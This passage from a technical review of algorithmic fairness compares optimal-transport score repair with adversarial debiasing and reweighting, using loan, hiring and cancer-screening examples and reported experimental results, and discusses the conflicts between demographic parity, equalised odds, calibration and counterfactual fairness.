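which simplifies to $\eta > h_a$. In the loan example the cut-offs are 0.58 and 0.38, so group A gets factors of 0.42 and 0.58, and group B gets 0.62 and 0.38. The developer usually doesn't know the cut-offs in advance. The algorithm therefore adjusts the proportions during training, measures the remaining gap and halves the range of possible values each time. It also relies on a model that reads the group, and anyone who may use such a model could apply the two cut-offs directly.

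### Guarantees and practical demands

The table compares the standard transport repair of a finished model with its two rivals.

| | Transport repair | Adversarial training | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Parity at every threshold, up to sampling error | Parity if the best possible adversary learns nothing from the scores | Independent labels in the weighted training data |
| Accuracy | Lowest possible squared error under parity, if the model is the best predictor | Depends on the penalty's strength and on how training goes | Weights not chosen for accurate decisions under parity |
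| Access to the model | Scores only | Training code, usually for a model with gradients | Training data and the ability to retrain |
| Sensitive attribute | For fitting and for each decision | For training only, if the predictor is blind | For training only, if the model is blind |
| Stability | Same result every time, apart from ties and random splits | Can diverge, stall or overshoot | Like ordinary training, unless some weights are very large |
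| Cost | Sorting the scores | Training two networks together, often at many settings | One training run |

The main drawback of transport repair is that it needs the sensitive attribute at decision time. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) cites four transport methods for models that are already trained, and three of them use the attribute.

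Access to the model matters most to a bank that buys its scores from another company, because it can repair the scores but cannot retrain the model. Adversarial training is also awkward for gradient-boosted trees, a common choice for tabular financial data, because their predictions jump when the splits change. Shilova and colleagues mention a variant that trains an adversary against such trees. The version of adversarial training in the AIF360 toolkit covers binary classification on tabular data, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets about methods for reducing bias.

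Weights become large when one combination is rare. If only two of the 40 people in group B had repaid and the overall rate were still 48%, each of the two would get a weight of 9.6. The model would then learn about good borrowers in group B almost entirely from those two people.

### Transport against constrained training

Jiang and colleagues compared their methods with constrained optimisation, which trains a model subject to limits on the gaps in acceptance rates. One version sets the limits at a single threshold. The other, listed as "Adv. Constr. Opt.", sets them at 21 thresholds. Despite the "Adv." in its name, this second version has no adversarial network, so the experiment does not test adversarial training.

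The four datasets cover the incomes of 48,842 people in four groups by race and sex, the credit risk of 1,000 Germans in two age groups, the responses to a marketing campaign of 41,188 bank customers in five age groups, and crime in 1,994 American communities in eight groups by racial composition. In each cell of the table, the first number is the disparity, which is the gap in acceptance rates between two groups, averaged over all thresholds and summed over all pairs of groups. The second is the error rate averaged over the same thresholds.

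| Method | Census income | German credit | Bank marketing | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.806 / 0.198 | 0.103 / 0.319 | 0.610 / 0.138 | 7.649 / 0.195 |
| Limits at one threshold | 0.166 / 0.198 | 0.149 / 0.320 | 0.076 / 0.110 | 2.003 / 0.263 |
| Limits at 21 thresholds | 0.203 / 0.207 | 0.021 / 0.307 | 0.184 / 0.105 | 1.628 / 0.275 |
| $W_1$ penalty | 0.044 / 0.208 | 0.003 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.151 | 0.039 / 0.315 |
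| $W_1$ penalty, blind | 0.023 / 0.233 | 0.010 / 0.309 | 0.018 / 0.131 | 0.051 / 0.315 |
| Rank matching after training | 0.042 / 0.214 | 0.023 / 0.327 | 0.062 / 0.144 | 0.680 / 0.363 |

On the census data, the penalty reduces the disparity, summed over six pairs of groups, from 0.806 to 0.044. The average gap per pair therefore falls from 13 percentage points to less than one. The average error rises only from 0.198 to 0.208, but the error rate at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 14.2% to 19.9%. Rank matching, the simpler transport method, reaches the same disparity with an error rate of 17.4% at that threshold.

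On two other datasets, the penalised models seem to have reached very low disparities by giving nearly everyone the same decision, which would explain their identical error rates and the lack of any gap between groups. On the German data, both versions of the penalty and the method with limits at 21 thresholds had an error rate of 30.6% at a threshold of 0.5, with no gap. On the communities data, both versions of the penalty had an error rate of 31.3%, again with no gap. Rank matching kept the German error rate at 25.8% but did poorly on the communities data. It left a disparity of 0.680 there, or 2.4 points per pair of groups, and its error rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 32.1%, slightly worse than that of the penalised models.

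Constrained optimisation had a lower average error than every transport method on the census, bank and communities data. Part of this advantage comes from how error is measured. If a score $r$ is the correct probability and the threshold is random, the decision is wrong with probability $2r(1 - r)$, which is 0.42 for a score of 0.7. Replacing that score with 1 lowers the error to 0.30, although 1 is a worse estimate of the probability. Making scores more extreme can therefore lower the average error. This may explain why both constrained models had a lower average error than even the unconstrained model on the bank data, but made more errors than it did at a threshold of 0.5 (10.5% compared with 9.4%). On the communities data, constrained optimisation also made fewer errors than the transport methods at a threshold of 0.5, but its disparity was 32 to 51 times that of the penalised models.

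### Comparing methods at the same strength

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identifies two common mistakes in comparisons of fairness methods. One is to compare methods that close the gap between groups by different amounts, since a method that closes most of the gap will usually look more accurate than one that closes all of it. The other is to start from models of unequal quality, so that a fairness method gets credit for a better underlying model.

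They address the second problem with a procedure called unprocessing. They take a model trained under a fairness constraint, keep its scores and choose the group cut-offs that make its decisions most accurate, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. They then pick the model with the best unprocessed accuracy and set new group cut-offs for each permitted level of disparity.

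Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from US census surveys with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each. They combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods and tried 50 settings for each combination. In every case, adjusting the cut-offs of the single most accurate model matched or beat all other models, within the margin of error. On three of the five census datasets, that model came from a fairness method, which had improved the scores themselves. One fairness method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model, whereas setting cut-offs added little time.

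Cruz and Hardt's study supports correcting a good model after training, but it supports transport only indirectly. It used equalised odds as its criterion and did not test transport, adversarial training or reweighting. The connection to transport is closer for demographic parity at one threshold, because Gaucher and colleagues showed that the best group cut-offs give the same decisions as thresholding the transport-repaired scores. Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data, where ordinary models may already be close to the best possible predictor, so results could differ for images and text.

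Chzhen and colleagues compared transport with other methods for predicting quantities, and unequal strength affects their experiments. They used five datasets, three kinds of model and 30 random splits of each dataset. Transport left the smallest gap in every comparison, but its squared error was up to about 30% higher than that of the most accurate rival. The next table shows the results for random forests. The rival is a reduction, a method that turns fair training into a series of ordinary training problems. The numbers in brackets are the largest gap between the groups at any threshold, in percentage points.

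| Predicted quantity | No repair | Reduction | Total transport repair | Partial repair, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rate | 0.020 (45) | 0.029 (13) | 0.033 (8) | 0.027 (13) |
| Law school grades | 0.046 (11) | 0.050 (4) | 0.064 (2) | 0.053 (4) |
| Grades in a youth survey | 0.055 (55) | 0.065 (7) | 0.070 (3) | 0.067 (7) |
| Grades in Portuguese schools | 3.59 (45) | 3.87 (7) | 4.18 (2) | 4.02 (7) |
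| University grades | 1.31 (10) | 1.40 (2) | 1.49 (1) | 1.43 (2) |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the error of a geometric repair that leaves the same gap as the reduction. It assumes that the predictions in the two groups are normal with equal spread, and that a repair of strength $\lambda$ adds $\lambda^2$ times the extra error of a total repair. The total repair's error is 6% to 28% above the reduction's, but at equal gaps the estimates range from 7% below to 7% above. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from requiring stricter parity. The reduction's estimated error is still slightly lower on four of the five datasets, so this comparison gives no evidence that transport is more accurate in practice when some disparity is acceptable.

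### Transport, adversaries and resampling side by side

Zeng and colleagues compared all three approaches in one experiment. They predicted income from census data, reoffending from criminal records, and admission to law school, with sex as the sensitive attribute for income and race for the other two. They used the same small neural network for every method and repeated each run 50 times with different random splits. The transport method was the repair by Xian and colleagues, and the adversary was a linear classifier. Instead of standard weights, they tested their own resampling method and FAWOS, an older method that adds artificial members of the disadvantaged group with good outcomes.

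At its normal setting, FAWOS adds enough artificial people to give both groups the same share of good outcomes. In the reweighting example, it would add 30 artificial borrowers who repaid to group B, so that 42 of the group's 70 borrowers had repaid, the same 60% as in group A.

The transport repair gave about the same balance of accuracy and parity as two other methods applied after training, one of which sets group cut-offs. Zeng and colleagues expected this, since all three are designed to approximate the same best classifier. Adversarial training did worse than Zeng and colleagues' own training method and never came close to exact parity. Strengthening the adversary beyond a certain point produced a gap in the opposite direction. FAWOS reduced the disparity but was less accurate than the new resampling method at every level of disparity. When set to exact parity, the new resampling method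 left a gap of 0.8 points on the census data and 3 points on the criminal records.

Zeng and colleagues suspect that instability during training limited the performance of adversarial training. The linear adversary may also have limited it, because a linear adversary can detect only a difference in average scores. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this common, simple form of the method than against adversarial training in general.

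In more recent work, Shilova and colleagues add a transport penalty, $W_2^2$, to the training of gradient-boosted trees. They report the best balance of accuracy and fairness among the methods they tested, for classification, regression and several groups. They also argue that correcting a finished model is generally worse than adapting it during training. Theory contradicts this for squared error when the rule may use the group and the finished model is the best predictor. Their argument is stronger when the rule can't use the group or the model is far from the best possible.

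### Where transport loses

Transport repair is of little use when the outputs have no natural order or the attribute does not divide people into groups. The standard rule needs a score distribution for each group, although Shilova and colleagues mention an extension to continuous attributes. In adversarial training, the adversary can predict a continuous attribute, such as age or income, as easily as a yes-or-no one.

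Zhang and colleagues used this flexibility on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Their model completed analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?". The attribute was a word's position along a direction in the embedding that separates male from female words. Without an adversary, the model's top answer was "nurse", followed by "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid". With an adversary, "nurse" still came first, but the next answers were "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "dentist". The model learned to remove a direction that only partly matched the gender direction. The alignment between the two was 0.55, where 1 would mean removing the gender direction completely.

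Adversarial training is also easier to adapt to equalised odds than transport repair. The adversary uses the true outcome only during training, when the developer knows it. A transport repair that matched ranks separately among borrowers who repay and those who default would require the lender to know, before making each loan, whether the applicant will repay.

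## What independence leaves unsettled

After repair, 20 of the 100 loan applicants share a score of 0.52. Twelve are from group A and had an estimated 60% chance of repaying, and eight are from group B and had an estimated 40% chance. Strong demographic parity requires the bank to treat them alike. Whether this is fair depends on why these estimates differ, which the score distributions don't show.

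### What a repaired score means

A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who have a score of $r$, a fraction $r$ repay. The original scores in the example are calibrated. After the repair, the repayment rate is 20 to 30 percentage points higher in group A than in group B among people with the same score. A bank that sets interest rates from the repaired scores charges group A too much for its risk and group B too little.

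If two groups repay at different rates, such as 62% and 38%, no repair can give scores the same meaning in both groups and also satisfy strong parity. Suppose a score has the same meaning in both groups, so that a fraction $c(r)$ of the people with score $r$ repay, whichever group they belong to. Each group's repayment rate is then its average of $c(R)$. Under strong parity, $R$ has the same distribution in both groups, so the two repayment rates would have to be equal.

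Parity conflicts with equal error rates too. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank's decisions have these properties:

| | Group A, before | Group B, before | Group A, after | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepted | 60% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Good borrowers accepted | 74% | 37% | 74% | 84% |
| Bad borrowers accepted | 37% | 10% | 37% | 45% |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 77% | 70% | 77% | 53% |

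Let $\pi_a$ be the share of group $a$ who would repay, and suppose that the bank accepts good borrowers at the same rate TPR in both groups, and bad borrowers at the same rate FPR. Subtracting one group's acceptance rate from the other's gives

$$(\pi_A - \pi_B)(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}).$$

If the repayment rates differ, parity holds only when TPR equals FPR, which means that the bank's decisions have nothing to do with repayment. In their review, del Barrio and colleagues derive a similar condition for the last row of the table. Under parity, accepted applicants repay equally often in both groups only if

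$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_A}{\mathrm{TPR}_B} = \frac{\pi_B}{\pi_A},$$

which is 0.61 in the example. The bank would have to accept 52% of group A's good borrowers if it accepts 84% of group B's.

Even without parity, other fairness criteria can conflict. Del Barrio and colleagues also show that two groups can have the same repayment rate among accepted applicants and the same value for both error rates only if their overall repayment rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

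### Whose records to believe

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without ill intent when there is little training data for one group. Parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. If the bank knew exactly who would repay, it would want to lend to 62% of group A and 38% of group B. For every 100 applications, equalising the rates with the fewest wrong decisions would mean making an average of 9.6 loans to members of group B who the bank knows will default.

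Instead of independence, Hardt and colleagues propose equalised odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. They argue that such a predictor can hardly be called discriminatory, since its predictions match the outcomes.

The usual reply is that the record may not show what happened. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, but police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. A model that predicts arrests perfectly would rate that group as more dangerous than it is. It would still satisfy equalised odds, because the criterion measures errors against the recorded outcome. So would a perfect copy of the recruiter in the earlier example, who underrates group B. This makes it hard to accept del Barrio and colleagues' advice to use equalised odds when past practice has distorted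 the recorded decisions.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace the dispute to two assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. They distinguish the qualities a decision should be based on, such as a student's ability, from the measurements used in their place, such as a test score. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are accurate. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups hardly differ in the underlying qualities. They prove that equalising the groups' outcomes is non-discriminatory under the second assumption. If the groups do differ, equalising discriminates against the better-performing group, and some of its members get worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

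"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim. The groups may differ today for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school, and a college may decide that these differences should not count. This reading supports parity even when the measurements are accurate.

For loans, the case for parity depends mostly on the moral reading, because a missed payment is more objective than a recruiter's opinion. But a loan only benefits someone who can repay it. At a threshold of 0.5, the repair gives loans to eight people in group B who each have a 40% chance of repaying, and we expect about five of them to default and damage their credit records. A job offer carries less of this risk, so the case for parity is stronger in hiring than in lending.

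### Inequality inside a group

The repair preserves the order of scores within each group, including any mistakes in it, and these can affect a whole subgroup. Suppose 20 of the 40 people in group B are recent immigrants, who make up the lowest-scoring two fifths of the group and half of the middle fifth. Before the repair, the bank accepts none of the immigrants and eight of the other 20 members. After it, the cut-off falls just below the middle fifth, so the bank accepts four immigrants and all 20 of the others. Groups A and B now have equal acceptance rates, but within group B the gap between immigrants and other members has doubled from 40 percentage points to 80.

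*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* lists this sensitivity to gerrymandering among the weaknesses of parity between whole groups. Treating immigrants as a separate group would fix this case, but only because someone thought to check for it.

### Levelling down

Equality can also come from making the better-off group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and object to it when it doesn't help the other group. Their example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can catch more of the missed cases by labelling more Black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk. If a gap remains, many fairness methods close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk, which leaves more cancers undetected without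 helping any Black patient.

Parity requires equal acceptance rates but does not set their level, so accepting everyone or nobody would satisfy it. Developers usually choose the most accurate option, and changing uncertain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the Fairlearn software's introductory example on US census data, with decision trees up to ten levels deep instead of four, and tried three fairness criteria. Each time, the software raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. Developers often report only the gap between the groups, which hides the loss to the group whose rate fell.

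The $W_2$ barycenter, the standard target of transport repair, has the same effect because it lies between the groups' scores at every rank. For example, suppose the 100 people are patients, their scores are correct probabilities of having cancer, and a hospital follows up with everyone who scores above 0.55.

| Rule | Followed up in group A | Followed up in group B | Patients followed up | Cancers found |
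|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 60% | 20% | 44 | 33.2 |
| Repair to the $W_2$ barycenter | 40% | 40% | 40 | 30.0 |
| Repair to the higher score at each rank | 60% | 60% | 60 | 40.4 |
| At least 40% of each group | 60% | 40% | 52 | 37.2 |

Repairing the scores to the barycenter drops 12 patients in group A, each with a 60% chance of having cancer. If the hospital has spare capacity, dropping them does nothing for group B.

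The third row uses a different target, the higher of the two groups' scores at each rank. In this example, that target is group A's distribution, which is also the $W_1$ barycenter. Nobody's score falls, but the scores overstate the risk on average, and the hospital has to pay for 60 follow-ups. With that many follow-ups, the hospital would find slightly more cancers, 41.2, by using the original scores.

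The last row follows Mittelstadt and colleagues' own proposal, minimum rate constraints. Every group must reach a chosen minimum, and lowering a group already above it gains nothing. They implement this by adjusting each group's cut-off separately, so in hiring and lending their method faces the same legal obstacles as the standard repair.

If the number of places is fixed, changing the target does not change who gets them, provided the target keeps ranks distinct. A bank that can make only 44 loans gives 36 to group A and eight to group B before the repair. With equal rates, it gives an average of 26.4 to group A and 17.6 to group B, which redistributes an average of 9.6 loans from A to B. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such redistribution can be justified for scarce goods and entrenched advantages. They mention American colleges that spend far more on men's sports than on women's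 and could not afford to fund everyone at the men's level.

### Where the gap comes from

A decision-maker who wants to remove only part of a gap needs to know its sources. For linear models, Tierny and colleagues divide the cost of a total repair into four parts. The prediction is a constant plus $\gamma A + \beta^\top X$, where $A$ is the attribute coded as a number and $X$ contains the other features. In group $a$, the features are normal with mean $m_a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_a$. The unfairness, which is the transport cost to the $W_2$ barycenter, is

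$$\gamma^2 \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(\beta^\top m_A) + 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, \beta^\top m_A) + \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma_A \beta}\Big).$$

The first three terms are the parts of the difference in means described earlier: the direct effect of the attribute, the effect of the other features, and their interaction. The last term, which Tierny and colleagues call structural bias, appears when predictions are more spread out in one group than in the other.

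Suppose a model predicts salaries in thousands of dollars for equally many men and women. It adds 2 for being a man, and men's longer average experience adds another 3. The standard deviation of the predictions is 6 for men and 4 for women. The four terms are 1, 2.25, 3 and 1, so the unfairness is 7.25. Setting the attribute's coefficient to zero and changing nothing else removes the first and third terms, which lowers the unfairness to 3.25.

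Tierny and colleagues' experiments suggest that the main source varies by dataset. The table shows the largest gap between groups at any threshold.

| Correction | Crime in communities | Law school grades | Blood pressure in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Direct effect only | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Differences in averages | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| All four parts | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

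In the law school data, almost the whole gap came from the coefficient of race, and correcting it did not noticeably raise the error. In the crime data, most of the gap came through other features, and removing it raised the root mean squared error from 0.15 to 0.19. In the blood pressure data, which covered more than 130,000 patients, only the full correction made much difference, and it raised the error by just 1%.

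These labels describe a fitted model, so they can change when a developer adds a feature. If the salary model also included job title, some of the "direct" effect of being a man might become an indirect effect of holding a senior job. An employer also cannot tell from the decomposition which part of the gap is unjust.

### Matching within outcomes or departments

One way to allow for differences that seem legitimate is to match people only with others who are alike in the relevant respect. Matching within each true outcome leads to equalised odds. The bank doesn't know the outcome when someone applies, but a training penalty can match people in past data, as Medina-Olivares and colleagues' penalty did.

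For a finished model, Hardt and colleagues use a separate cut-off for each group, with a lottery between cut-offs where necessary. Each cut-off gives a pair of acceptance rates, one for good borrowers and one for bad, and a lottery can give any pair in between. The bank then looks for the best pair it can reach in both groups.

In the loan example, this pair of acceptance rates is 74% for good borrowers and 37% for bad ones. For group A, the bank keeps its ordinary cut-off of 0.5. In group B, it accepts the top two fifths, half of the middle fifth and about 6% of the second-lowest fifth. It therefore accepts 60% of group A and 51% of group B. Of its decisions, 31.1% are wrong, compared with 31.6% under parity.

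Applicants in the second fifth of group B have only a 20% chance of repaying, and the bank accepts a few of them only to raise group B's acceptance rate for bad borrowers to group A's. Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion that Hardt and colleagues also define, applies only to good borrowers and avoids such loans.

Another option is to match people within levels of a legitimate factor. In an example from Chiappa and colleagues, women apply more often to university departments with low admission rates. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If three quarters of men apply to the first and three quarters of women to the second, the university admits 50% of men and 30% of women. Total repair would close this 20-point gap. Matching ranks within each department would change nothing, because men and women already have the same chances there.

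Chiappa and colleagues express this with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The arrow from sex to admission is unfair, while the path from sex through choice of department to admission may be fair. They say only that a college could regard the choice as outside its responsibility. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects would treat that path as unfair too, and the mathematics works with either judgement.

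### Counterfactually fair regression

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, from May 2026, conditions on a student's intrinsic ability $V$, which nobody observes directly and which is independent of the sensitive attribute. Ability and the attribute both influence features such as homework and class participation, which in turn influence later grades. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its distribution would stay the same when the student's attribute changed, with ability held fixed and chance events, such as a distracting neighbour, drawn again.

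Changing the attribute in this way amounts to drawing a random member of the other group with the same ability. Counterfactual fairness therefore requires strong parity at every level of ability, and the best fair prediction uses the familiar formula at each level $v$:

$$g(r, a, v) = \sum_b p_b \, Q_{b,v}\big(F_{a,v}(r)\big).$$

Here $F_{a,v}$ and $Q_{b,v}$ describe the scores of people with ability $v$ in the two groups, so a student is ranked against equally able members of their own group.

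Because ability does not depend on the attribute in this model, parity at every level of ability implies parity overall. Counterfactual fairness is therefore stricter than ordinary parity and usually changes predictions more. In the department example, matching within each department changed predictions less, because men and women tended to choose different departments.

The method needs a formula that recovers ability exactly from the features and the attribute. The theory takes this formula as given and also assumes that scores are bounded and continuous, and that their distribution changes only gradually with ability. The algorithm divides ability into intervals and runs the usual repair within each one. Wide intervals mix students of different ability, while narrow ones contain too few students. The best number of intervals grows roughly as the cube root of the sample size $n$.

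With high probability, the remaining unfairness is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The constant in the bound is large. With two equally large groups, scores between −1 and 1, and a distribution that changes at a rate of at most 1, a sample of 10,000 people requires 15 intervals and gives a bound of 5.5. The unfairness cannot exceed 1 in that case, so the bound is uninformative until the sample reaches about 2.6 million people. It is mainly useful for showing how fast the method improves as the sample grows. The paper also proves that, under these assumptions, no method can estimate the best fair predictor with a squared error that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$.

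A simulation shows how ordinary rank matching can pair the wrong people. Ability, which is uniform between 0 and 1, raises the feature $X$ in one group and lowers it in the other, and the outcome is almost equal to $X$. A total repair matches high values of $X$ in one group with high values in the other, so it typically pairs the most able members of one group with the least able of the other. The repair achieves perfect parity but leaves a quarter of the counterfactual unfairness.

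In this example, the total repair shifts every score by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared error. The counterfactual repair shifts each score by the person's ability, which adds 1/3 on average. An older method that predicts from ability alone adds about 0.42, which is no better than giving everyone the same prediction.

For its main test on real data, the paper used a law school dataset of more than 21,000 students to predict the first-year grades of Black and white students. It estimated ability in two ways, with a causal model and with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden numbers. All results are relative to the unrepaired model.

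| Estimate of ability | Method | Error | Counterfactual unfairness | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| | Total repair | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| | Counterfactual repair | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder | Ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| | Total repair | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
| | Counterfactual repair | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

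With the causal model, the new method is about as accurate as a total repair and leaves a tenth as much counterfactual unfairness. With the autoencoder, it leaves 77% of the gap between Black and white students. If the estimated ability were independent of race, removing the unfairness at each ability level would also have removed the overall gap. The autoencoder must therefore have attributed much of the gap to ability, and the repair does not remove that part. The same students and grades can thus lead to very different conclusions about what is fair, depending on how someone estimates ability, which nobody can observe.

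### When a counterpart is a counterfactual

Rank matching pairs an applicant with a counterpart in the other group. This alone does not justify treating the counterpart's score as the one the applicant would have had with a different race or sex.

Matching people by rank gives the score a person would have had in the other group if two conditions hold. Suppose that everyone's score depends on a single hidden quantity $U$. The first condition is that $U$ has the same distribution in both groups, and the second is that the score in each group $a$ is an increasing function $h_a(U)$. A person's rank in their own group is then the rank of their $U$, so the member of group $b$ with the same rank has the same $U$ and scores $h_b(U)$, as this person would have in group $b$. The first condition fails if the distribution of $U$ differs between groups, for instance because only the strongest members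 of one group apply. The simulation breaks the second, because ability lowers the score in one group.

Scores and group labels are not enough to determine whether the conditions hold, because the distributions look the same whether people would keep their order as members of the other group or have it reversed. Adding recorded outcomes does not solve the problem, because Hardt and colleagues prove that situations can share the same joint distribution of score, attribute and outcome yet have different causal structures that call for different judgements about fairness.

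A small distance between counterparts is not evidence that they are well matched either, because optimal transport minimizes the total distance whatever caused the difference between groups. Better evidence would be an independent measure of ability, which can show whether matched people are equally able. In the simulation, this check would expose the false twins. Researchers can also send employers applications that are identical except for the name. This shows how employers respond to perceived race or sex, but not how an applicant's schooling would have differed if they had been of another race or sex.

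Causal models go further but require stronger assumptions. Chiappa and colleagues correct each affected feature separately. Suppose women of a certain age and nationality have 12 years of education on average, comparable men have 13, and a particular woman has 14. Her remainder is the 2 years above her group's average, and adding it to the men's average gives her corrected value, $13 + 2 = 15$. This is valid only if the remainder is independent of sex. Estimated remainders often are not, so Chiappa and colleagues use a transport penalty to bring the remainders' distributions for women and men closer together.

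On census income data, the correction raised the error rate from 18.3% to 19.5%, and adding the penalty raised it to 20.6%. The penalty lowered the normalised distance between the sexes from 0.98 to 0.62, so much of the dependence remained. Even a distance of zero would not prove that the correction was right, because the penalty forces the remainders to look independent whether or not the causal model is true. The model also treated the effect of sex on working hours as fair and its effect on education as unfair, which is a moral choice.

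A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that the repaired score averages their own score with that of someone at the same rank in the other group. It would need a causal argument to claim that this other person's score shows how the applicant would have scored as a member of that group. Parity does not depend on that claim.
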